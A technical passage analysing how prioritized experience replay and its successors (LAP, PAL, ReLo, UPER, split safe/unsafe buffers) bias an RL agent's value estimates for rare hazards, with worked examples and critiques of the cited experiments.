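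With the squared loss and uniform sampling, the harmless outcomes pull with a strength of 0.99 × m and the bad outcome pulls with 0.01 × (100 − m). These balance at m = 1, the right answer. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, PER raises the distances to the power 1.36:

0.99 × m^1.36 = 0.01 × (100 − m)^1.36

The solution is m = 100/(1 + 99^(1/1.36)), so the agent treats the action as about 3.3 times as bad as it is.

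DQN's clipping of TD errors amounts to using the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. A bad outcome can then pull no harder than an error of 1, however severe it is. Under uniform sampling, the balance is 0.99 × m = 0.01 × 1, so the estimate is about −0.01, a hundredth of the true cost. PER at β = 0.4 draws the bad outcome more often, which restores a little of its severity:

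0.99 × m^1.36 = 0.01 × (100 − m)^0.36

This gives m = 0.12.

| Loss | Uniform sampling | PER, β = 0 | PER, β = 0.4 | PER, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −1 | −5.4 | −3.3 | −1 |
| Huber | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

These figures assume that the buffer contains the bad outcome at its true rate, that the agent trains to convergence with fixed α and β, and that it can set this one estimate without changing its other estimates. They also assume that the theorem's conditions hold and that PER computes priorities from the unclipped error. If PER uses the clipped error instead, the Huber estimate at β = 0.4 is only −0.03.

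Full correction (β = 1) restores the result of uniform sampling, which is the true mean only if the loss is squared. With the Huber loss, raising β to 1 moves the estimate further from the true mean, from −0.12 to −0.01. This happens because the Huber loss clips the gradients of large errors, and the importance weight cancels the oversampling of those errors, which was the only thing offsetting the clipping.

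Such errors can change what the agent does. Suppose that a precaution removes the danger but gives a reward of −0.5. Its outcome never varies, so training with any of these losses gives the correct value of −0.5. The true value of taking the risk is −1, so the agent should take the precaution. An agent trained with the Huber loss values the risk at between −0.01 and −0.32, so it skips the precaution. If the bad outcome were −10,000, the true mean would be −100, but the Huber estimate under uniform sampling would still be −0.01, and PER at β = 0.4 would move it only to −0.39.

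With the squared loss and the usual schedule, the agent becomes less cautious as training goes on. If the precaution reduces reward by 1.5, the agent values the risk at −3.3 at the start and −2.0 halfway through, and takes the precaution. About three-quarters of the way through, the estimate rises above −1.5 and the agent abandons it. That is the right decision by average return, but the designer may not expect a policy to drop a safety measure late in training. The early bias also exaggerates rare gains, so it doesn't make the agent cautious in general. The same agent would value a 1% chance of winning 100 at 3.3 instead of 1, and would give up too much reward to gamble.

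Reward clipping erases severity before the transition is stored. With DQN's limits, the −100 enters the buffer as −1, and a squared loss with full correction then learns the mean of the clipped outcomes, −0.01. Either kind of clipping is enough to make a catastrophe look like a minor setback, so removing only one gains nothing in this example. Removing both requires another way to keep training stable, such as the smaller steps on rare, large errors that PER with full correction provides.

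### Replacing the weights: LAP and PAL

Fujimoto and colleagues propose two replacements for PER that use no importance weights. Loss-adjusted prioritized replay (LAP) trains with the Huber loss and gives each transition a priority of

max(|δ|^α, 1)

so every transition with an error below 1 has the same priority. In that range the Huber loss is squared, and prioritizing would push the exponent above 2. For larger errors the loss is linear, and prioritizing raises the exponent from 1 to 1 + α. The floor of 1 also ensures that no transition's probability falls close to zero.

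Prioritized approximation loss (PAL) samples uniformly and builds the effect of LAP's priorities into the loss, which is squared for small errors and proportional to |δ|^(1+α) for large ones. PAL and LAP have the same average gradient, so a difference in their results shows what prioritized sampling contributes beyond the change in the loss.

They first tested both on five simulated robots, adding them to TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. Ten runs on Humanoid, the hardest task, gave these average returns:

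| Method | Return on Humanoid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, uniform sampling | 6,438 | ± 349 |
| TD3 with PER | 5,629 | ± 174 |
| TD3 with LAP | 7,856 | ± 706 |
| TD3 with PAL | 8,266 | ± 519 |

LAP and PAL performed about equally well on all five tasks, so Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from changing the loss and that prioritized sampling added little. A plain Huber loss did worse than the original squared loss, scoring 5,039 on Humanoid.

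They attribute PER's poor results to its bias towards outliers, which the theorem makes plausible because their settings give an exponent of 2.36. But they list only β = 0.4 for PER and report no run at β = 1, the obvious test of this explanation. They also tried three values of α for LAP and PAL on one task, while keeping PER at the settings Schaul and colleagues chose for Atari.

On ten Atari games, prioritized sampling mattered more. These are the changes in final score compared with Double DQN:

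| Method | Mean change | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| PER | +38% | +15% |
| LAP | +148% | +24% |
| PAL | +20% | +7% |

LAP beat PER in nine of the ten games, while PAL did worse than PER in six. The medians are a better guide than the means, since the large gap between LAP's mean and median suggests that a few games account for most of its average gain. Fujimoto and colleagues expected prioritization to help more in Atari because some games have rare rewards or require long sequences of actions. These results fit those of Schaul and colleagues, whose fully corrected agent still did better than uniform sampling.

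Higher scores do not mean that either method estimates the value of rare disasters more accurately. In the −100 example, LAP with α = 0.4, the setting used for the robots, gives an estimate of about −0.06. This is better than the −0.01 from a plain Huber loss, but still about 16 times too small. Fujimoto and colleagues defend some distance from the mean, arguing that a more robust estimate can work better when the learning targets are themselves estimates. But this robustness comes from giving less weight to extreme outcomes, which include hazards. LAP also samples hazards less often than PER does, because its floor raises the priority of every ordinary transition. With α = 0.6 in the 10,000-transition buffer, LAP samples each hazard about 4 times as often as uniform sampling would, compared with 15.6 times for PER.

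*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why PER has trouble with continuous actions. Algorithms such as TD3 train two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that picks actions the critic rates highly. A large TD error often means that the critic's estimate for that situation is wrong, so training the actor on such transitions updates it using inaccurate values. Importance weights do not fix this, because they change how much a transition counts but do not make the critic more accurate. The proof is weaker than the paper's headline claim, because it shows only that a larger TD error can go with a worse actor update on some transitions.

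Their method trains the critic on high-error transitions using LAP and the actor mostly on low-error ones, and both also train on a uniformly drawn share. They report large gains over PER and LAP on standard robot tasks. With LAP priorities and α = 0.6, the inverse sampling draws each rare hazard for the actor about a quarter as often as uniform sampling would, until the critic's error on it falls. This keeps the actor from learning from a wrong estimate, but it also delays learning about the hazard.

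### Do weights still matter in large networks?

All these calculations assume that changing a transition's weight changes what the network learns. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that for large classifiers this is true mainly early in training. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. At first the weights shifted the predictions as expected. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights classified about the same share of test images as dogs. They also agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

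The likely explanation comes from the theory of simpler, linear models. If a model can classify every training example correctly, it doesn't have to trade mistakes on one class against mistakes on another. Further training moves the boundary between the classes towards the one farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in a language model trained to recognize paraphrases. They also found it in images with 5% of the labels deliberately wrong, because the network memorized the wrong labels.

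Removing images of one class, however, had a lasting effect that weighting the remaining ones more heavily did not undo. PER does not remove anything from the buffer, so this result does not imply that its sampling would outlast its correction. PER draws the same stored transitions more often, and in the theory the effect of repetition fades in the same way as the effect of weighting. If a network can fit everything in the buffer, both the oversampling and its correction should lose their effect.

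Later work mostly supports the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it formally through the behavior of gradient descent. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the weights' effect appeared early in training and then faded, and that penalizing large network parameters (L2 regularization) restored part of it. Byrd and Lipton had found the same and were uneasy that the weights' influence then depends on an unrelated setting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are less sensitive to weighting, but focuses on retraining only a network's last layer, where the model is too small to fit all the data.

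The early effect is useful in itself. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network learns distinctions between common classes faster than those between rare classes by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, which is about three here. Weighting removes this delay, and both versions eventually reach the same result.

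How much of this carries over to PER depends on whether the network can fit its targets. In the −100 example it cannot, because the same state and action lead to two different outcomes and no single estimate matches both. The weights therefore determine the estimate, however large the network is. But if each state is a slightly different camera image, a large network could memorize which images came before an accident. The weights would then lose their influence, and the network would no longer be estimating a 1% risk.

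Ordinary replay training probably stops well short of that point. DQN replays each transition about eight times before its buffer discards it, and the transition's target changes in the meantime, whereas some of Byrd and Lipton's networks needed 200 passes to settle. An agent trained at length on a fixed store of old experience would be closer to the conditions in those experiments. None of these studies trained a value network, so this is a prediction from classification experiments.

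### How PER differs from a rare-event sampler

With β = 1, PER is a true importance sampler because it draws from one distribution and corrects by the exact ratio to another. It estimates the average update over the buffer, whereas a rare-event sampler such as the one by Corso and colleagues estimates how often a system fails in the world. These quantities differ in several ways that matter for safety.

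A rare-event sampler changes what happens in the simulator, so it can produce failures that nobody has yet seen, whereas PER can only replay what is already in the buffer. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 episodes and the buffer covers 10,000, the buffer has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

The weights also differ in their numerator, which is the true probability of an event in importance sampling but 1/N, the probability under uniform sampling from the buffer, in PER. PER can therefore be used without knowing real hazard rates, but it cannot correct for them. If a designer sets the simulator to produce a hazard in 1 episode out of 10 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the buffer reflects the simulator's rate, and full correction returns the agent only to 1 in 10. To correct to the deployment rate, the designer would have to store the simulator's importance weight with each episode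 and multiply the PER weight by it, which requires knowing the true hazard rate.

The buffer can still be the right baseline for how likely each outcome is after a given action in a given state, which Q-learning depends on. If the training environment behaves like the real one, the buffer contains these outcomes at roughly the right rates, however often the agent visited the state. The overall frequency of hazards in the buffer is less meaningful, because it also reflects old policies and random exploration. Fujimoto and colleagues' Atari agents, for example, begin by acting entirely at random, and a random agent may crash far more often than a trained one. PER's weights do not adjust for this, but Schaul and colleagues note that a designer can combine PER with a separate correction for the difference between old and current policies.

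PER also doesn't estimate the probability of failure. An experimenter could divide the total weight of the hazardous draws by the total weight of all draws, but in the 10,000-transition example the result would be close to 0.1%, the share of hazards in the buffer, which counting would also give. If the buffer held no hazards, the result would be zero. To learn how often the trained agent fails, the experimenter has to test it separately, either with enough episodes at the true hazard rate or with a rare-event sampler whose weights correct the results to real-world probabilities.

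## Does a large prediction error mark danger or only noise?

A hazard that is new to the agent produces a large TD error, but so does a harmless random reward, and a hazard that the agent already predicts well produces almost none. PER therefore replays some hazards often and others rarely, depending on what the agent has seen and learned.

### Four cases

Suppose the buffer of 10,000 transitions holds ten new hazards, ten falls from a cliff that the agent has already learned about, 100 harmless coin flips and 9,880 ordinary transitions. With the proportional version and α = 0.6, PER replays them at these rates:

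| Transition | TD error | Replay rate compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip worth +1 or −1 | 1 | 3.8 times |
| Cliff whose cost the agent has learned | 0.01 | 0.24 times |
| Cliff the agent has never entered | none stored | never |
| Newly met hazard | 10 | 15 times |
| Ordinary transition | 0.1 | 0.96 times |

The best estimate for the coin flip is 0. Even after the agent has learned this, every stored flip still has an error of 1, so its priority never falls. The flips make up 3.8% of draws, compared with 1.5% for the new hazards, and their share grows as the agent improves at everything else. It reaches 14% when all the other errors have fallen to 0.01, and 39% when they have fallen to 0.001. Because gains and losses are equally likely, the extra replay does not shift the estimate away from 0 on average. But it wastes updates and makes the estimate fluctuate, which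 also disturbs the learning targets of earlier states, since those include the estimate.

Once the agent has learned the cliff, falls are replayed less often than ordinary transitions. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn quickly, but networks forget. Updates on other transitions can shift the estimate for the cliff, and because the priority of each fall is then out of date, any one fall waits about 1,300 batches on average for its next replay, compared with 313 under uniform sampling. An agent that avoids the cliff also adds no new falls to the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. Schaul and colleagues suggest that priorities could also be used to choose which memories to erase. Falls from a learned cliff would be among the first erased, and they warn that some old experience may need protection to stop the agent from going round in cycles.

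Prioritized replay can't help with a cliff the agent has never fallen off. Pan and colleagues call this problem insufficient coverage and show it in a simple grid-like world, where the agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one. Early in training, the states drawn from the buffer left large parts of the square almost empty, with or without prioritization. In their curve-fitting test, cutting the training set to 400 examples removed most of the advantage of prioritized sampling, even though every priority was up to date.

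The newly met hazard is the case that PER handles as hoped. The extra replay continues until the agent predicts the outcome.

### Hazards that strike by chance

Many real hazards are both dangerous and random. For example, an action might have a 1% chance of a reward of −100 and a reward of 0 otherwise. An agent that has learned the action's true value of −1 still has an error of 99 on each stored disaster, and more training won't remove it. Prioritized experience replay (PER) keeps replaying these disasters for the same reason it keeps replaying coin flips.

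This is a problem for any method that removes noise from the priority. A perfect filter would also remove the remaining error on the disasters as noise, because the agent has nothing more to learn about the average. That is right for average return, but a designer who wanted the agent to keep practising on disasters would have to get the extra replay from another signal.

### What Schaul and colleagues conceded

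In the original paper on prioritized experience replay, Schaul and colleagues write that the TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. They add in the appendix that the absolute error ignores randomness in rewards and transitions, as well as limits on what the agent can observe and what its network can represent. Any of these may make a transition unlearnable.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* tests prioritizing transitions by how much their error has changed since their last replay. A stored coin flip would get a priority close to zero, because its error is the same every time. But the measure is noisy, since it also reflects whatever the agent replayed in between. It did no better than the absolute error in preliminary experiments, although the paper notes that this may reflect its nearly deterministic environments more than the measure.

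Another variant gives positive errors a higher priority than negative errors of the same size, on the argument that an outcome can be worse than expected in many ways but better in only one, so good surprises are more informative. The results were inconclusive. This variant works against safety, because an unexpected crash produces a negative error and so gets lower priority than an equally large positive error.

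A footnote suggests raising a transition's priority while its errors keep the same sign and lowering it when the sign changes. This would not lower the priority of the coin flip, because a stored flip has a fixed outcome. A recorded +1 always has an error of about +1, so its priority would keep rising.

### ReLo: prioritizing the loss that learning can remove

Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, prioritize transitions by an estimate of how much of the error is reducible, instead of by the size of the error. Agents such as DQN keep a second, lagging copy of the network, called the target network, which they use to compute learning targets. ReLo, the paper's method, takes a transition's loss under the current network, subtracts its loss under the target network, sets negative results to zero and adds a small constant. Once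 an agent has learned that a coin flip between +1 and −1 averages 0, both networks predict about 0 and have a squared loss of about 1, so the difference is close to zero.

The clearest test was a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 2 in the far corner and, near the centre, a state with a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. PER replayed the random state very often and failed to solve the task with limited experience. Uniform sampling and ReLo did better. Sujit and colleagues note that all the methods would eventually find the best policy, so the noise only slowed PER's learning.

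On larger benchmarks, ReLo had higher aggregate scores than PER, with five runs per task. It beat both uniform sampling and PER on six of nine simulated robot tasks. They also measured the trained agents' TD errors on four of these tasks:

| Task | Uniform sampling | PER | ReLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Quadruped, running | 0.62 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| Quadruped, walking | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.07 |
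| Walker, running | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

PER, which concentrates on large errors, ended with larger errors than uniform sampling on three of the four tasks.

After a newly met hazard is first replayed, ReLo can give it the lowest possible priority while the agent is still learning it. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −10 and the current and target networks both predict 0. Both losses are 100, so the difference is zero. After a few updates, the current network might predict −3, which lowers its loss to 49. The difference is now −51, which ReLo sets to zero. The hazard gets its first replay because new transitions enter at the highest priority.

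The priority rises when the current network is worse than the lagging copy, which happens when the agent starts to forget. If the copy still predicts −10 and the current network has drifted to −7, the difference in loss is 9. ReLo can therefore preserve what the agent has learned about a cliff, as long as the agent replays that transition before the copy drifts as well. This arithmetic treats each estimate in isolation. In a real network, updates on one transition also change the estimates for others, and Sujit and colleagues report that the average difference before clipping tends to be positive. Some of ReLo's advantage may still come from repairing forgotten estimates rather than from finding what the agent has yet to learn.

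### Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate method, UPER. It is designed to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. The paper compares PER's weakness to the noisy TV problem, a thought experiment in which an agent that seeks out surprises gets stuck in front of a screen showing static.

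In theory, the average squared prediction error splits exactly into two parts: the variance of the learning target, which is noise (aleatoric), and the squared distance between the agent's estimate and the target's true mean, which learning can reduce (epistemic). If a coin flip gives a reward of +1 or −1 and the agent values it at 0.5, the average squared error is 1.25, of which 1 is aleatoric and 0.25 is epistemic.

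The agent does not know the true mean, so UPER estimates these quantities with an ensemble of ten predictors. Each one outputs a set of quantiles, values that divide the possible returns into equally likely ranges, instead of a single number. Each predictor trains on a random half of the transitions, which keeps them from becoming identical. UPER then computes three numbers for a transition:

- A is the variance of the ensemble's average predicted distribution and stands for aleatoric uncertainty.
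- E is the variance between the predictors, averaged over the quantiles, and measures their disagreement.
- δ² is the squared gap between the learning target and the ensemble's average prediction.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add δ² to E because predictors can agree with each other and all be wrong. The priority is

p = ½ log(1 + (δ² + E)/A)

Information gain replaces the TD error as the priority, and the rest of the PER algorithm stays the same. The formula comes from a simple problem in Bayesian statistics. If someone's uncertainty about an average has variance σ², one observation with noise variance s² reduces that variance to σ²s²/(σ² + s²). The information gained, measured as the drop in entropy, is ½ log(1 + σ²/s²). If both variances are 1, the gain is 0.35. If σ² stays at 1 and the noise variance is 100, the gain is only 0.005, so a noisy observation is less useful for learning the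 average.

The priorities for the running examples are as follows if the predictors agree and capture the distribution exactly. The new-hazard and learned-cliff rows use an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 for the predicted distribution.

| Stored transition | Priority in PER | Priority in UPER |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip worth ±1, learned | 1 | 0.35 |
| Coin flip worth ±100, learned | 100 | 0.35 |
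| New hazard costing 10, valued at 0 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Cliff learned to within 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Disaster from the 1% risk, learned | 99 | 2.3 |
| Harmless outcome of the same risk, learned | 1 | 0.005 |

UPER ranks the new hazard first and gives both coin flips the same modest priority, which is a clear improvement on PER. It also keeps the rare disaster well above the coin flips, although the agent has learned how bad it is on average.

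The practical formula does not separate epistemic uncertainty from noise as cleanly as the theory does. The squared prediction error δ² compares the agent's prediction with a single outcome, so it includes that outcome's noise. Once the agent has learned a coin flip worth +1 or −1, its epistemic uncertainty is 0, but δ² is still 1. Dividing by A compensates for this by measuring each error against the spread the agent already expects. A disaster's error is extreme even relative to that spread, so the disaster keeps a high priority. With the ideal epistemic term, its priority would be 0 once the agent had learned the average, so the imperfection helps with rare hazards.

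The quantiles can also miss rare outcomes altogether. In their first test, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used 30 quantiles, the lowest marking the worst 1.7% of outcomes. A disaster with a 1% probability falls below that quantile, so under uniform sampling all 30 would settle at the harmless value and the agent would value the risk at 0. They acknowledge that quantile methods often fail to capture low-probability regions and therefore underestimate variance.

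The first test offered a choice between five options with the same average reward, 2, and noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. PER drew the noisiest option far too often. Once the averages are known, its priorities would make it draw that option about eight times as often as the quietest one. UPER estimated the averages more accurately, with an error close to that of an oracle given the true distance between each estimate and its average. Each draw in this test replaced the stored reward with a fresh one, as in the statistical problem behind the formula, whereas an ordinary replay buffer repeats the same outcome, which provides no new information about the average.

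The second test was a maze with noisy rewards near the start and a larger, fixed reward at the end. PER again concentrated on the noisy states, while UPER replayed more of the later part of the route and learned faster. PER still learned faster than uniform sampling, so the wasted replay reduced its advantage without eliminating it, unlike in the ReLo grid.

The main test used 57 Atari games with three runs per game. UPER had a higher median score than the original PER agent, a quantile agent with uniform sampling, and two quantile agents with TD-error priorities, one of which used the same ensemble as UPER. The paper plots the medians but doesn't give their values. In a further comparison that changed only the priority within the ensemble, UPER beat the TD error, uniform sampling and the epistemic estimate on its own. Training UPER took about 162 hours, against 150 for PER.

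The tuning favoured UPER. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues adjusted its learning rate, an optimizer constant and the priority exponent on five games, but kept the published settings for the standard baselines. Two of those games, Asterix and Chopper Command, are also the paper's examples of large gains. The ensemble agents with other priorities used UPER's settings, which may not have suited them. In a smaller test with a different type of agent and two runs per game, UPER did better than PER on four of five games and about the same on the fifth. The team chose these games because earlier work suggested that PER was useless or harmful there.

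The Atari results don't show that UPER handles hazards better. The games are nearly deterministic, so random rewards probably explain little of the gain. Noise from the agent's own changing value estimates is a more likely explanation.

### Does less noise lead to better agents?

The wider evidence is mixed. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested a version of prioritized experience replay (PER) that uses an estimate of the expected TD error, averaged over possible outcomes, to avoid prioritizing noise. They also tried updating the target network less often. These changes can prevent the large spikes in error that PER causes in neural networks, but the resulting agents generally did no better than agents trained with uniform replay. In control tasks, where the agent has to find a good policy, none of the prioritized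 versions consistently beat uniform sampling.

Averaging the error would also hide how severe a rare outcome is. If an action has a 1% chance of a reward of −100 and is otherwise harmless, and the agent values it at 0, the expected error is −1. Ordinary PER would give the stored disaster an error of 100. The averaged error is a better guide to how far the estimate has to move, but it gives the action no more priority than one that always yields −1.

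In 2020, Pan and colleagues also found cases where PER did not beat uniform sampling, including two simulated robot tasks. On their small control problems, tripling the number of updates per step from 10 to 30 helped neither method much, which suggests that the agents had little left to learn from the stored experience. The speed-up they proved for prioritized sampling applies only to early training. In their example, 1,000 estimates each start with an error of 2, and the loss equivalent to prioritized sampling reduces the total error from 2,000 to 570 faster than the ordinary squared loss does. Noise can explain only part of PER's uneven results, since outdated priorities and poor coverage would remain without it.

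The most recent of these methods does not use the TD error. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, argue that the TD error is unreliable in continuous control because small changes in an action or observation can cause large swings in the value estimate, even for well-learned transitions. Their agents learn from camera images. Each transition's priority is the sum of its novelty, which is how badly a network reconstructs the image, and its surprise, which is how badly an ensemble of models predicts the next state. Yamani and colleagues report faster learning than existing methods on simulated control tasks.

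This solves the coin-flip problem, because a random reward does not change the image. But a flickering screen would have a high priority, as in the noisy TV problem. A crash would have a high priority only while it looked unfamiliar or was hard to predict, however harmful it was. Yamani and colleagues have therefore changed which kind of noise gets a high priority, and their priority depends even less on harm than the TD error does.

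### When noise does less damage

In a deterministic environment that the agent can observe fully, prediction errors don't come from chance, so a large error means that a big enough network still has something to learn. Atari games are close to this, which helps explain why prioritized experience replay did well on them. On real roads and power grids, the agent cannot see every cause of what happens next, so a large error may be only noise.

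Drawing at random also limits the damage. An agent that always replayed the largest error would replay nothing but coin flips once the other errors fell below 1. Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based version to be more robust still, because it ignores how large an outlier is. In the earlier buffer, the two versions divide the draws as follows:

| Sampling rule | Coin flips, ±1 | New hazards | Coin flips, ±100 | New hazards |
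|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, α = 0.6 | 3.8% | 1.5% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Rank-based, α = 0.7 | 13.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Proportional, errors capped at 1 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The rank-based version protects against very noisy rewards, since the 100 coin flips can never take more than 21% of the draws. When the stakes are small, it replays the flips more often than the proportional version does, because it ignores how small their errors are. Capping the errors keeps the noise down in both cases, but it also gives a hazard the same priority as a coin flip. Schaul and colleagues suspect that such clipping is why their two versions performed alike on Atari.

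Full importance weights also keep the extra replay of noisy transitions from biasing the estimate, although the draws are still wasted.

Some errors that look like noise are also worth replaying. If an icy road and a dry one look almost the same to the agent, the difference in outcomes seems random. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that replaying such transitions pushes the network to learn to tell the situations apart, if the observations contain enough information. This may be PER's most useful effect for a safety designer. UPER would count the difference in outcomes as aleatoric uncertainty until the network had learned to distinguish the roads, so it might assign low priority to a hazard that the agent could have learned to recognize.

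### What would show that PER finds hazards

A direct test would require labeling the hazards in the buffer by the harm they cause, without reference to the agent's errors. The experimenter could then compare the hazards' share of the draws with their share of the buffer throughout training. It would also help to count the hazards among the highest-priority transitions. In the example buffer, the ten largest errors all come from new hazards when the coin flips are worth ±1, but none of the 100 largest do when the flips are worth ±100.

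A test of these methods should include harmless random events whose prediction errors are as large as those of the hazards, or a method could score well by finding large errors of any kind. The test should also count unpredictable hazards separately from predictable ones, and include hazards the agent has already learned, to see whether it forgets them. The experimenter would then run the trained agents with hazards occurring as often as in deployment and compare how often each agent causes harm, including one trained by uniform sampling with the same number of updates. This comparison is needed because a method could replay hazards often and still produce an agent that does not avoid them.

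The main experiments in the PER, ReLo and UPER papers measure scores, returns and errors in value estimates, not whether large prediction errors mark danger. Sujit and colleagues do count draws of the random state in their grid, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues map which parts of the maze each method replays. These measurements show that TD-error priority can select noisy transitions. The nearest equivalent for rare events is the digit-recognition test by Schaul and colleagues, in which all misclassifications were equally harmful.

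## What changes when replay is prioritized by harm instead of error?

A replay method can choose experiences by the damage they involve. A person or a program marks each transition as safe or unsafe, and the agent replays the unsafe ones more often, whatever their TD error. This addresses two of PER's weaknesses, because a harmless coin flip gets no extra replay and the agent keeps replaying a cliff that it already predicts well. The method still can't replay a cliff that the agent has never encountered.

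### Agents forget the failures they stop having

An agent that learns to avoid failures also stops collecting examples of them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action. After the blocking ended, the agent was penalized for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on newer data. An ordinary agent that had mastered the game Pong showed the same instability, with the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action repeatedly moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

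*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) tried a fairly direct form of failure replay on an agent that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. Whenever an episode ended in a negative reward, the researchers saved its starting state, and with some probability they began a later episode from a saved state. The agent's value estimates changed noticeably and it moved more cautiously, but its average reward per episode did not improve. Fewer crashes and slower progress could cancel out in that average, so the result does not settle whether the agent became safer.

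### Two buffers and a fixed ratio

A more common design keeps safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and fills each training batch with a fixed number from each. If the share of unsafe transitions in an ordinary buffer fell from 1% to 0.01% as the agent improved, a uniformly sampled batch of 512 would contain about five of them at first, but later only about one batch in 20 would contain any. With two buffers and an equal split, every batch contains 256. The unsafe buffer also fills slowly, so old failures stay in it for a long time.

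The oversampling therefore grows as failures become rarer, in this example from 50 times the natural rate to 5,000 times. PER's extra replay instead fades once the agent predicts the failure.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used separate buffers for safe and unsafe transitions in a system that learns a model of its environment. The system stores up to a million transitions and draws half of each batch of 512 from each buffer. Before the agent acts, the system simulates the next few steps and estimates the probability of a catastrophe with a network trained on human judgments. If the probability is too high, a planner substitutes another action.

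Xu and colleagues then correct for the oversampling with importance weights. If 0.1% of the stored transitions are unsafe, full correction gives each unsafe transition a weight of 0.002 and each safe one a weight of about 2. The objective is then the same as under uniform sampling, as it is with PER at β = 1.

Xu and colleagues tested their system on five simulated tasks, such as steering a puck around a barrier, with five runs per task. The base algorithm, without safety additions, kept causing catastrophes after its performance levelled off. A version of the method from *Trial without Error*, to which they added the split buffer, caused far fewer, and they credit the buffer. But that version also blocked dangerous actions and penalized the agent for attempting them, so the comparison cannot separate the three effects. The full system had the fewest catastrophes relative to its performance,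 with almost none on the puck tasks, but it also used the split buffer, and they did not test it with a single buffer for comparison.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot. Their safety critic is a network that predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode. The simulator labels a state unsafe if such a failure follows within H steps. An unsafe example's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for each step before the failure, so it is 0.28 when the failure is 25 steps away. A filter then makes the smallest change to the robot's action that keeps the predicted safety from dropping too quickly.

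Each batch is 20% safe and 80% unsafe experience, with no importance weights to correct this. Ju and colleagues explain that failures become rare as the robot improves, so a critic trained on recent experience would fit the current stage of training and forget earlier kinds of failure. They call the unsafe buffer a long-term memory.

They compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor that treats only the last stretch before a fall as unsafe. These are the results when random shoves disturbed the robot:

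| Measure | Terrain | Two-buffer critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before failure, in steps | Flat | 30 | 12 |
| Warning before failure, in steps | Uneven | 25 | 17 |

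The critic misses fewer failures and warns earlier, but it raises about five times as many false alarms. The absolute rates are hard to trust because the paper gives an accuracy of 62%, while a predictor that misjudges 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones should be right about 92% of the time.

With the filter, the robot stayed upright more often than a robot trained without one or a robot with an earlier type of learned filter. Ju and colleagues varied the horizon H and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall, while 50 steps made the filter too cautious. However, their list of settings gives H as 5. They did not vary the 80% share or try a single buffer. The critic also differs from SafeFall in its labels, its loss and its use of five networks, with the most weight on the most pessimistic predictions, so any of these could explain the extra caution.

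### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

Xu and colleagues treat the bias from oversampling as something to remove. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, want to keep it. They work with tabular Q-learning. At each step the agent either replays a stored transition, with probability v, or takes a real step. The probability of replaying a given transition is

w(s, a, s′, r) = [var(s, a) / Σ var] · [e^(−br) / Σ e^(−br′)] · 1/L

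The first factor is this state and action's share of the total reward variance. The second favours low rewards, more strongly as b increases. The third divides the probability equally among the L next states seen with that reward. This requires no labels, but the rewards must already reflect the harm.

The second factor sums over the distinct rewards seen rather than over transitions, so it does not depend on how often a disaster happened. A reward of −100 seen once adds one term to the sum, as does a reward of 0 seen a thousand times. Frequency still matters through the variance.

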